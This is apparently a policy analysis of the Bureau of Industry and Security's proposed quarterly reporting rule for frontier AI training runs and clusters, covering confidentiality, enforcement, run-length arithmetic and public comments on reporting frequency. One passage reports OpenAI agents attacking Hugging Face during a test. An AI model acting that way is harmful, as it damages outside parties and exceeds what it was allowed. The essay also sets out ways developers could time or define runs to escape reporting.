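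The request for all raw data is harder to defend. A study with 100 experts produces at least 100 records of people working with a model, and BIS would have needed specialists in biology and in AI testing to read them. The most worrying records would contain usable instructions for causing harm. Sending them to BIS would have created another copy for someone to steal, while BIS was still asking the public how it should store the information. The institute allowed companies that could not share raw data to report at least the range and distribution of results. That would have been the better general rule, and BIS could then have asked for particular records when something in the distribution looked alarming.

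BIS could have adopted nearly all of this without changing the regulation. It could add topics and prescribe the form of the answers, and under its existing rules a survey response is already inadequate if it gives only aggregate figures, such as an average, where BIS asked for specific ones. But the institute wanted the material included in the notifications, which would have turned a short email into a large quarterly report and removed the division between the two stages.

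Even a more detailed report would rely on the company's own account. In ordinary surveys, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct. Section 705 also lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but BIS did not propose doing either routinely. Chaudhry suggested a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS about risks their employer had missed or misdescribed, and a registry of large collections of AI chips that officials could compare with the notifications. The employee channel would have been the better check on red-team results, because a chip registry can reveal an unreported cluster but not a misleading safety test.

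### Who could have seen the answers

BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive". Even the short email could have been valuable to a competitor or an investor, because it would have revealed a company's plans for a very large model or datacenter months before any public announcement.

Section 705(d) of the DPA protects information that the president deems confidential or for which the company requests confidential treatment. Anyone who willfully discloses it without a finding that secrecy would harm the national defense faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. BIS's regulations already apply this protection to every survey response. The quarterly email would have come before any survey, but BIS said in the preamble that it would protect everything submitted under the rule. A company could also have requested confidential treatment in the email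 itself.

The public would have learned little from the reports. In a notice about an earlier survey of the space industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that it released data only in aggregated form and that responses were exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Aaron Holmes's July 2024 request for the companies' AI disclosures was therefore unlikely to succeed. Even aggregated figures would have been difficult to publish under the AI rule, because with at most 15 companies reporting, and perhaps only two or three training at the largest scale, a total could have revealed a single company's plans.

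It is less clear how widely BIS could have shared the information within the government. The DPA once had a second confidentiality clause, on records from the price controls of the early 1950s, which barred disclosure "to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted it in 1992. The remaining clause doesn't mention other agencies, so BIS could probably have shared companies' answers with the Defense Department, whose needs were the main legal justification for collecting them. The Center for AI Policy hoped it would, and suggested regular meetings with the Pentagon's AI office. METR asked BIS to publish guidelines on what it might share inside and outside the agency.

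METR was also concerned about theft. BIS planned to receive notifications at an ordinary email address. METR suggested that BIS publish an encryption key so that only authorized staff could read the notifications, restrict access internally, and add automated defenses against phishing. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform, which seems better suited to companies' answers, since they would have described how the companies protected their weights.

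### What BIS could have done about a worrying answer

The proposal gave BIS no power to approve, delay or stop a training run. The developer in the earlier example could have started its run in September whatever it had told BIS in May, and even if BIS had never asked it any questions. As Steptoe noted, BIS could not have required a company to take any particular measure on the subjects it asked about. A company would have complied with the rule even if it had reported that its model gave substantial help with biological weapons and that it planned to release the model anyway.

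Officials would have needed some other power to act on the reports. Mayer Brown, Winston & Strawn and Skadden expected them to inform export controls, but those controls govern what leaves the country. Neither Mayer Brown nor Winston & Strawn pointed to an existing power over what a company trains or releases in the United States.

BIS could have enforced only the duty to report, and it's unclear how well it could have done that. Its regulations set out penalties for people who fail to answer a survey or other request they have received, but a company that never sent its quarterly email would not have received a request. Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have "significant bite", because BIS proposed no separate penalty for failing to notify. Section 705(c) of the statute largely fills this gap by making it a crime to willfully fail to do anything that a regulation under the section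 requires. That would cover a missing notification if prosecutors could show the failure was willful.

Dorsey also warned of civil penalties, but the civil remedy in BIS's regulations is a subpoena followed by a court order, not a fine. A $10,000 criminal fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. The possible year in prison is a stronger deterrent, at least for the people responsible.

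Winston & Strawn also worried that BIS's definition of "knowledge" might oblige companies to report tentative plans. The definition, borrowed from the export regulations, covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. But the paragraphs that impose duties never use the word, and BIS did not define "plans". A developer with a budget and a reserved cluster but no final decision would have had to judge for itself whether it had a plan to report.

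## Whether quarterly notices could catch a training run lasting a few months

BIS's filing dates would have been 90 to 92 days apart, so whether it heard about a training run before the run ended would have depended on how long the run lasted and how far ahead the company had planned it. Developers seldom publish when training starts and ends, but outsiders can estimate the length of a run from its size and the speed of the computers.

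### How long large runs last

A run's length is its number of operations divided by the cluster's actual speed, which is well below the theoretical maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cluster exactly at BIS's threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At a third of that speed, it would need about 35 days (3 million seconds) to perform 10^26 operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, would take about 174 days.

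It is reasonable to guess that a training cluster averages a third of its theoretical maximum speed, judging by one of the best-documented runs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations over 89 days. Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips, so the cluster averaged roughly 30% of its theoretical maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Those days were a "snapshot period" within pre-training, not the length of the whole run. Despite the interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and its engineers had to step in significantly only three times. A developer can therefore predict fairly well when a run of this kind will end.

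Durations for other large models, newest first, are similar:

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Days of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | No figure | 90–120 (press estimate) |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
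| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |

The range for Astra comes from Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which gives no source for it. The hardware figure is better sourced. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips.

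The other six rows cover the only models above 10^25 operations in Epoch AI's list of notable models with known or estimated training durations. That list gives no duration for any Claude model, or for any OpenAI model after GPT-4. Its figure for Grok 3 is lower than the 4.6 × 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, but both are well above BIS's threshold.

All six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days, close to the gap between BIS's filing dates. The runs also show no sign of getting longer. xAI used about 17 times as many operations to train Grok 3 as OpenAI used for GPT-4, but took slightly less time because it had a much larger cluster.

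Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. It also estimated the longest run worth doing. A developer that has to finish by a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with worse algorithms and chips. If these improve by a factor of e^g a year, a run of L years is worth L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, or about 4-fold together. This makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. If the trend in training time continues, developers would reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

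*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a forum post, argues that two of this model's assumptions are false, although past run lengths fit all but the shortest of the limits it produces. In a comment on the post, an Epoch AI staff member still defended the argument as an upper bound and wrote that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. For BIS's purposes, the exact limit matters less than whether runs would be longer or shorter, because longer runs would have been easier to catch.

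### The chance that a run spans a filing date

A training run that starts on a random day and lasts D days has about a D/91 chance of being under way on at least one quarterly filing date. A run of 92 days or more is certain to include one.

| Run | Days | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips of the generation after the H100 | 14 | 15% |
| 10^26 operations on a cluster at BIS's threshold | 35 | 38% |
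| A run as long as Meta's 54-day snapshot period | 54 | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 90 | 99% |
| 5 × 10^26 operations on a cluster at BIS's threshold | 174 | 100% |

The rows with 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations assume that the cluster runs at a third of its maximum. Quarterly reporting looks better suited to catching training runs for the biggest models than runs that only just cross the threshold, and this difference would have widened as clusters grew. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips. A cluster with that many of the newer chips would perform 10^26 operations in three and a half days.

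Companies choose when to start training, though, so one that wanted to stay off the list could have started on 16 July and finished by 14 October, 90 days later. Grok 3's run would just have fitted in that window. But this would have been legal only if the company had no plan for the run on 15 July, which is hard to believe of a run that uses 100,000 chips for three months.

### What the six-month look-ahead changes

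Each notice was to cover the next six months, so BIS could have learned of a run before it started. A filing date at any point between the company's decision to do the run and the end of the run would have been enough. If that period was shorter than 91 days, the chance that it included a filing date is its length in days divided by 91.

| Days between decision and start | BIS hears before the start | BIS hears before the end of a 35-day run | BIS hears before the end of a 90-day run |
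| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 38% | 99% |
| 14 | 15% | 54% | 100% |
| 30 | 33% | 71% | 100% |
| 60 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 92 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A company that decided on a training run at least 92 days ahead would always have had to tell BIS before starting, even if the run lasted only a few months, because filing dates are never more than 92 days apart. If it decided more than six months ahead, BIS would first have heard about the run between three and six months before the start.

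Companies do seem to plan their largest runs this far ahead, because they first have to buy the chips and find the electricity. According to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026), Musk said on 28 June 2026 that xAI planned to release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. If those models were above the threshold and the rule had been in force, xAI would have had to list most of them on 15 July. Companies have much less reason to plan a smaller run far ahead when they already own the cluster, and a research team could decide on one in days.

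Training plans can also change between notices. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold at that point. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted one large run on 28 August. A notice filed on 15 July could easily have given BIS the wrong dates for these runs. The draft regulation in the Federal Register set no duty to correct an outdated notice, so BIS would have learned of the changes from the next quarterly notice, on 15 October.

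### Three runs on the calendar

The examples below assume that training proceeds at a third of theoretical speed, that BIS takes two weeks to send its questions, and that the company uses all 30 days to answer. The two weeks are a guess, since BIS set itself no deadline.

A company might decide on 10 January to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 June. On a cluster at BIS's threshold, the run would take 104 days and end on 13 September. The company would have listed the run on 15 January, 137 days before the start, and answered BIS's questions by 28 February. The rule handled this case best, because BIS would have known the training plan and the security measures three months before training began.

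Even here, BIS would have learned about the finished model late. On 15 July, the company would have been 44 days into the run, and its answers, due on 28 August, could at most have covered tests on a partly trained model. Test results for the finished model would have been due on 28 November, after the 15 October filing and 76 days after training ended. Epoch AI notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends, so people could already have been using the model by the time BIS read its red-team results.

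BIS might not have received those results. If the company had no further runs planned on 15 October, it could have relied on the regulation's text, which asked only about planned activities, and sent an affirmation of no applicable activities. The draft did not provide for BIS to send questions after such an affirmation. BIS could still have sent the company an ordinary survey, and a leading developer would usually have had another large run planned. But if a company trained one very large model and stopped, BIS could have received answers about the company's plans but not about the finished model.

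A run that a company decides on and finishes between two filing dates is the hardest to catch. Suppose a company decides on 20 July to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, starts on 1 August and finishes 42 days later, on 12 September. On 15 July it has no run to report, and by 15 October the run is over and no others are planned. Under the preamble, which also covered the past quarter, the company would have reported the run in October, 33 days after it ended, and answered questions by 28 November. Under the regulation's own list of what a notice should contain, it would not have reported the run.

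A company can also cross the threshold without having planned to when training began. For example, a developer with 50,000 H100s, half of BIS's cluster threshold at 16-bit speed, might start a run of 8 × 10^25 operations on 1 May that should end on 26 June. It has nothing to report. On 10 June, after good results, it decides to continue to 1.5 × 10^26, which will take until 13 August. The run passes 10^26 operations on 9 July, and the company files its first notice on 15 July, with 29 days of training left. BIS's questions would reach the company during the run, but the answers, due on 28 August, could arrive 15 days after it ends. If the company extended the run only to 1.05 × 10^26, training would end on 13 July, two days before the filing date, and BIS might receive no notice.

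Developers probably don't often extend a pre-training run past its planned length. They usually set the length in advance, because they make smaller adjustments to the model's weights as the end approaches. Meta set a schedule of 1.2 million steps for Llama 3.1 405B, and a developer who wanted to train for longer would have to rework a schedule like that. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it does, is much easier to add afterwards, and a company can continue it for as long as the model keeps improving.

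### A dangerous ability found mid-run

The proposal was weakest at giving BIS prompt notice of dangerous capabilities discovered before training ended. Developers also test models during training, and a test might show halfway through a run that a model can break into well-defended computer systems. The company would have had no duty to tell BIS until the next filing date, up to 92 days away. BIS would then have needed time to send questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The delay could therefore have reached 122 days plus the time BIS took to send its questions. If that took two weeks, the total would have been 136 days, about a month and a half longer than Grok 3's entire training run.

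A company that made its discovery on a random day would have waited an average of 46 days for the next filing date. BIS would have had the answer an average of about 76 days after the discovery if it sent its questions on the filing date, or 90 days if it took two weeks to send them. If the discovery came at a random point in a 90-day run, BIS would have had the answer before training ended in about 22% of cases with same-day questions and about 13% with the two-week delay.

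These figures assume that a company's answers would have covered only what it knew on the filing date, but the draft regulation didn't specify this. Without changing the regulation, BIS could have instructed companies to update their answers on the day they replied to include anything they had discovered since filing. With that instruction, in a steady cycle where BIS took the same time each quarter, the longest delay would have been about 92 days and the average 46.

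OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a real example of such a discovery. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was delaying the model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

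Under BIS's calendar, the next filing date after 7 August would have been 15 October, six weeks after the release. Allowing two weeks for BIS's questions, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 28 November. If OpenAI had filed on 15 July and BIS had asked for up-to-date answers, OpenAI would have had to describe the problem by 28 August, six days before the release, which would have helped only a little.

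The government did hear in time. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. But OpenAI was making the delay public anyway, so its openness is weak evidence of how a company would act if it wanted to keep a bad test result quiet. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked BIS to add reports outside the quarterly schedule for significant unanticipated developments.

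### What BIS would have learned from clusters

Companies use clusters for years, much longer than the few months a training run takes. Reports of clusters would therefore have let BIS identify and question companies able to start a large run at short notice, even when they had none planned.

The thresholds for training runs and computing clusters complement each other more than BIS explained. At a third of its theoretical speed, a cluster below 10^20 operations per second needs at least 35 days to perform 10^26 operations. Anyone finishing such a run sooner on a single cluster would have had to own or rent one large enough to report. BIS would therefore most likely have known about the hardware used for the shortest runs, which are the least likely to span a filing date.

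The remaining gap is runs of 35 to 91 days on clusters too small to report. About 38,000 H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 91 days. A company with between 38,000 and 100,000 of them could have decided on a run after one filing date and finished it before the next, without reporting the run or the cluster. At half their theoretical speed, about 25,000 would be enough.

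Companies can also divide a run between clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Two clusters of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, joined only by links slower than BIS's 300 Gbit/s threshold, would each have been too small to report, but together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Dividing a run is harder than training in one place because the clusters must exchange results over the slower link, so companies are more likely to do it because of how they build their datacenters than to avoid reporting to BIS.

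Even with a complete list of clusters, BIS would not have known what anyone was doing with them. A cloud provider might use 100,000 chips to serve customers, run thousands of small experiments or train one enormous model. If a developer rented the cluster, BIS would have had to identify the developer from the provider's answers.

### When does a run end?

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to identify the first and last days of a run, which the examples above take as given. Meta followed Llama 3's pre-training with six rounds of post-training and collected new human judgments for each. According to NDTV Profit, xAI finished training the model underlying Grok 4.5 by late May 2026 and added data from the coding tool Cursor in "supplemental training". On 28 June, when people at SpaceX and Tesla were already testing Grok 4.5, Musk wrote that reinforcement learning was still improving it significantly.

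If this had been a reportable run, it could have ended in late May, at the end of the supplemental training, or whenever xAI stopped the reinforcement learning. BIS would have needed to know which, because on 15 July a company that considered the run finished in May would have had nothing to list under the regulation's wording, while one that considered it still going would have had a current activity to report.

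It is also unclear which operations count toward the reporting threshold. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that xAI's reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and that the model could spend many hours on its attempts while training continued in parallel. The attempts use computing power, but the model learns only when the developer updates its weights. BIS defined training as a process by which a model "learns from data", so a developer could have argued that the attempts didn't count. Excluding them could have made a run near 10^26 operations unreportable.

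Reinforcement learning can also go on for a long time. The longest run in Epoch AI's list, which trained OpenAI Five to play a video game, lasted 296 days. A run that long would have spanned at least three filing dates. Continuous training would therefore have helped BIS in one way, because the company would always have had something to report. But each set of test results would have described a version of the model that the company had since changed. A developer might have tested a model in August and reported the results in November, when it was already offering customers a version with three more months of training.

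### What a quarterly calendar could catch

Quarterly notices would have worked better for information that changes over months or years, such as a company's large clusters, its main training plans and how it guards its weights. BIS would usually have learned about these before training began, and a delay of a few weeks would have done little harm. BIS also needed this information most for its stated purpose of judging whether the defense industry would have models to use.

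Test results are harder to get in time through quarterly reports. For a model that stayed in development for many months, quarterly answers would have given BIS a reasonable record of how its abilities had grown. For a developer that releases a new model every month or two, BIS would often have been reading about a model that was already on sale. It could have used those results to prepare for the next model or to warn other agencies about the present one, but it could not have used them to discuss the release with the company beforehand.

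The clear gap in quarterly reporting is sudden events. If someone had stolen a model's weights on 16 July, a company whose answers covered only what it knew on the filing date could have waited 135 days, until 28 November, to report the theft.

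## The dispute over how often to report

BIS explained its choice of quarterly filing in one sentence of the Federal Register notice, saying that it would give the government timely information and that a regular schedule would help companies plan and reduce their burden. It asked for public comment on the frequency and on other ways to get reports in time. Trade associations said four filings a year were too many. AI safety groups said a fixed calendar would miss sudden developments, though most accepted quarterly filing as the basic schedule and wanted extra reports in between.

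METR called the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope" but took no position on how often companies should report, and Omaar did not mention the schedule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the whole rule as an abuse of the DPA, so its objection applied to any reporting interval.

### Why the trade associations wanted fewer filings

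The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wrote that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting, and it recommended annual reports. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) would have accepted either annual or semi-annual reports. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

Their main complaint was about staff time. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, which SIIA calculated as about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three associations thought this was too low, and CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the work would take longer because a company would have to coordinate the people who run its computers, build its models and test them, the business teams that forecast how much computing customers will need, and the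 lawyers who support them all.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also described 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any one company, but it is the lowest average BIS's figures allow. The average rises if fewer companies share the 5,000 hours. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours a year, or 250 a quarter. So BIS may have expected considerably more work per company than its critics assumed.

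None of the three associations offered its own estimate of the hours. Some of their members could probably have supplied one, because SIIA seems to have known what was in the January 2024 survey. SIIA commented on the benchmarks BIS had collected, asked for questions that focused less on whether a company would "pause" development, and thought BIS should be more realistic about the role of outside evaluators. A count of the hours companies had spent on that survey would have been much better evidence than anything in the letters, and BIS could also have asked for one.

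The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule and argued that compliance costs were minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running large clusters. A rough calculation supports this. An H100 chip running at a third of its top speed would take about 83 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so at a rental price of $2 an hour, the smallest reportable run would cost about $170 million. If each company needed 3,300 hours a year to comply, ten times BIS's estimate, it would spend about $670,000 at $200 an hour, or 0.4% of the cost of that one run.

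This also weakens SIIA's concern about start-ups. A start-up that can spend $170 million on a training run can afford to report it.

Reporting takes staff time as well as money. The people who run a model's red-team tests understand the results best, and a company can't quickly hire more of them. If they spend a week each quarter answering BIS, they lose a week of testing. This is the industry's strongest objection, and the Center for AI Policy's comparison doesn't address it. But the objection supports asking fewer or shorter questions about testing at least as much as it supports requiring less frequent reports.

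### Could BIS have kept up?

CCIA also argued that BIS would struggle to review so much information so often. SIIA warned that an overwhelming volume of data could make the reports less useful to BIS.

Fifteen companies filing quarterly would have sent BIS up to 60 sets of answers a year. If BIS had taken two weeks to send its questions after the 15 April filing date, the answers would have been due on 29 May, leaving 47 days to read them before the next notifications arrived. If companies had 60 days to answer, as CCIA asked, BIS would have had 17 days, so the longer deadline makes sense only if companies also reported less often.

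Still, 47 days is a reasonable amount of time for at most 15 sets of answers. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours to write, which is about two and a half years of one person's work, and reading a report takes less time than writing it. A small team with the right expertise could have coped even if the true figure was several times higher. BIS did not say how many people it would assign, and the Center for AI Policy thought adequate resources would be crucial.

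Filing less often would not have reduced the amount of information reported by much either, unless companies also left things out. An annual report would have to cover a year of new training runs and test results. It would mainly avoid repeating details that may hardly change from one quarter to the next, such as a company's security measures and arrangements for guarding its model weights.

To limit repetition, BIS had already promised in the preamble that companies with "no additions, updates, or changes since the last report" could send a simple notification. But it left this promise out of the draft regulation, which allowed a short affirmation only if a company had no applicable activities at all. Under that text, a developer in the middle of a long training run would have had to list it again, and BIS would then have had to send questions on all four topics again.

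The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and CCIA proposed letting companies affirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation. BIS could have addressed these comments by copying its sentence from the preamble into the regulation. That would have removed much of the repeated work without delaying any new information.

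### What an annual schedule would have missed

The associations did not say what should happen to the six-month look-ahead if companies filed less often. If it stayed at six months, semi-annual notices would no longer overlap by three months, and annual notices would leave half of each year uncovered.

Suppose companies filed only on 15 January, and one had reserved a cluster a year in advance for a 90-day run starting on 1 August. Its January notice would cover plans up to 15 July, so it would not have to list the run. The run would end on 30 October, 77 days before the next filing date. If the regulation still required companies to report only planned activities, the company would never have to notify BIS of the run.

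The table shows how often BIS would have heard about a 90-day run, assuming the run starts on a random day of the year.

| Schedule | Decided a year ahead: BIS hears before the start | Decided 30 days ahead: BIS hears before the start | Decided 30 days ahead: BIS hears before the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Semi-annual | 100% | 16% | 66% |
| Annual | 50% | 8% | 33% |

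BIS could have fixed the problem in the first column by asking for twelve months of plans instead of six. But MIRI (2024) pointed out that progress is so rapid that developers already struggle to know everything they will do in the next six months. Plans for the second half of a year would often be guesses, and they would still miss runs that a company decides on at short notice.

Annual filing would have hurt reporting on test results more than reporting on plans. With annual filing, if BIS took two weeks to send its questions and companies had the 60 days to answer that CCIA wanted, BIS could have learned of a dangerous test result 439 days after the company found it, compared with 136 days under the proposal. Many developers would have released at least one newer model by then.

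The best case for annual reports comes from BIS's own legal argument, which the associations did not use. An agency can judge reasonably well from a yearly survey whether American companies can supply the defense industry with reliable and secure models. Quarterly reports are easier to justify if officials also want early warning of dangerous models. BIS gave both purposes but did not say how quickly it needed information for each.

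### Reports between the filing dates

Not all safety groups considered the quarterly schedule simply too slow. MIRI, for example, called it "generally appropriate" and thought that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. This is compatible with the semi-annual option that CCIA and SIIA would have accepted, but not the annual one.

MIRI wanted to add a duty to report significant unexpected developments without waiting for the next filing date. For example, a company that unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold, after leaving it out of its last report, would have to notify BIS promptly, perhaps within one business week. MIRI hoped this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing. It noted that post-training can greatly improve a model in less time than a large training run takes.

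Three other groups made similar requests:

- The Future of Life Institute, in the comment by Chaudhry, asked for notice of "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovery, with a further mention in the next quarterly report.
- Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted companies to report major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense within five days.
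- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and wanted BIS to request reports between quarters.

In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth organization Encode Justice also thought a quarterly survey should generally be adequate. But it wanted BIS to be able to ask additional questions in the two weeks before or after a new large training run, and in the two weeks before a public release. It was responding to a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before releasing it. After more review, the team judged the model unsafe, although employees disagreed about why.

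Encode Justice calculated that BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Its remedy would not have helped much if the nine days of testing ran up to the release, because a question sent two weeks before the release would have arrived before testing began. BIS would also have needed to know the release date, which the proposal did not require companies to include in notifications. Requiring the company to report the team's later verdict within a week would have worked better.

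Reports on request also add less than they seem to. Under the existing survey regulations, which Winston & Strawn described, BIS could already have sent a developer questions at any time, provided it met the DPA's conditions. But it would have had difficulty knowing when to ask. Requiring companies to report without being asked solves that problem.

MIRI's other proposal was to keep the reporting interval proportional to the typical length of large training runs. BIS would track how long runs lasted and how accurately companies predicted their plans, and adjust the filing dates accordingly. In 2024 the interval would have been close to the quarterly one BIS proposed, since the largest known runs lasted about three months.

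Tying the reporting interval to run length would have worked badly if run lengths diverged, however. If the longest runs grew to eight months, BIS would have had to ask for reports less often, and eventually less often than MIRI's own six-month limit allowed. A developer with a very large cluster, though, could have finished a reportable run in two weeks. Short runs are the easiest to miss, and the typical run length is a poor guide to them. MIRI partly anticipated this problem. It expected that BIS might need shorter intervals once AI systems contributed to AI research, and that run length might then stop being the main measure.

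### Who decides what is unforeseen?

Under every version of event-triggered notice, the company would have been the first to decide whether to report. The amount of discretion it had would have depended on the trigger.

MIRI's example leaves companies little room for judgment. A company either listed a run of more than 10^26 operations or it didn't, and BIS could later check this against the company's records. Palisade Research's trigger requires a company to judge which improvements are "major" and which implications are "imminent". The Future of Life Institute defined unforeseen behaviors as dual-use capabilities that one would not reasonably expect to result from the activities planned for the next six months. BIS could apply the "reasonably" standard afterwards, but only if it learned of an unreported behavior some other way.

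A more basic problem with "unforeseen" is that a developer that trains a model to write better software can say it expected the model to get better at hacking too. OpenAI could have made a fairly good argument of this kind about GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Under the institute's definition, the more dangerous a company expected its model to be, the less it would have to report within the week. Officials preparing for an attack need to know about a dangerous ability whether or not its developer expected it.

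Palisade Research separately asked that companies forecast when they or others would develop models with particular security-relevant abilities. This would have helped here because BIS could have compared the forecasts with what happened. If a company had predicted an ability for 2027 and it appeared in 2025, the company could hardly have claimed to have expected it that early. A company could still have protected itself by predicting early dates for every ability, but it would then have told BIS to expect the danger.

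A simpler trigger would have been a list of abilities. A company would have had to notify BIS within a week of its tests first indicating that a model had one of them, even if the company had expected it. BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model already contained the start of such a list. BIS could also have used the companies' own safety frameworks, which set out levels of dangerous capability. METR pointed to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a company could raise the levels in its own framework to avoid reporting, so BIS would have done better to write the list itself.

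Even a good list would not settle when a company has discovered a dangerous ability. The first sign is often one odd test result, which testers may need weeks to confirm. A company that had to report within five days might send BIS every odd result, or it might decide that nothing counted as a discovery until it was confirmed. Reporting channels for employees, which the Future of Life Institute, Palisade Research and IAPS all requested, would have discouraged companies from waiting for confirmation.

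The first course has a precedent in the debate over cyber-incident reports. In its *CIRCIA Reporting Requirements Comment Letter* (2024), SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, predicted that the low threshold in a separate federal proposal would produce a "flood of reports on low-risk incidents" that would cost companies a lot and tell the government little. BIS would have received fewer reports, since it would have dealt with at most 15 companies, but it could also have set its threshold too low. MIRI wanted prompt notice of "deviations from the stated plans", and training schedules often slip. BIS would have had to limit this to large changes, such as a new reportable run or a run moved forward by a month.

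### Would event reports have cost less?

Semi-annual reports combined with event notices would probably have taken companies less time than quarterly reports, provided the triggers for the notices were narrow. At 333 hours a year, each quarterly report takes about 83 hours, so a company that filed twice a year would save about 167 hours if each report stayed the same length. Two event notices a year, at a guess of 20 hours each, would reduce the saving to about 127 hours. The company would also have to pay someone to check test results against the triggers all year, but the leading developers already compare their results with their own frameworks, so the extra work should be modest.

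BIS would have had to keep some fixed reporting dates. If companies reported only when something happened, officials could not have told whether a silent company had nothing to report or had ignored the rule. With fixed dates, someone at the company would have had to write to BIS on a known day and would have risked prosecution for willfully failing to do so. Regular reports would also have given officials the plans and earlier test results they need to make sense of an urgent notice.

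Semi-annual reports with narrow event notices would have given both sides most of what they asked for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would have got two filings a year instead of the one it wanted, and the safety groups would have got notice of new runs and dangerous test results within about a week. But BIS would have learned about routine matters, such as changes in security measures, up to three months later than under its own proposal.

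### Who wrote, and what BIS answered

The leading AI developers do not appear to have published their own comment letters, though some may have filed comments without publicizing them. The industry's case therefore came from associations with many members that the rule would not have covered. SIIA, for example, has nearly 400 member companies, including academic publishers and financial information services, while BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report. The associations said they had drawn on their members' experience but did not say which members or how many hours those members had spent.

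BIS never responded to the letters in a final rule, where an agency normally answers comments on a proposal and explains what it has changed. It therefore left no public account of whether they had persuaded it to lengthen the interval, add event notices or keep the quarterly schedule.

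## What happened after the executive order was revoked

BIS stopped taking comments on 11 October 2024, 101 days before Trump took office, and did not issue a final rule in that time. It was at least planning to issue one. The Fall 2024 Unified Agenda, the government's periodic public list of rules that agencies are working on, placed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*. But BIS had dozens of other rules at that stage, and it spent its last weeks under Biden mainly on export controls, issuing new ones on AI chips and biotechnology equipment in January 2025.

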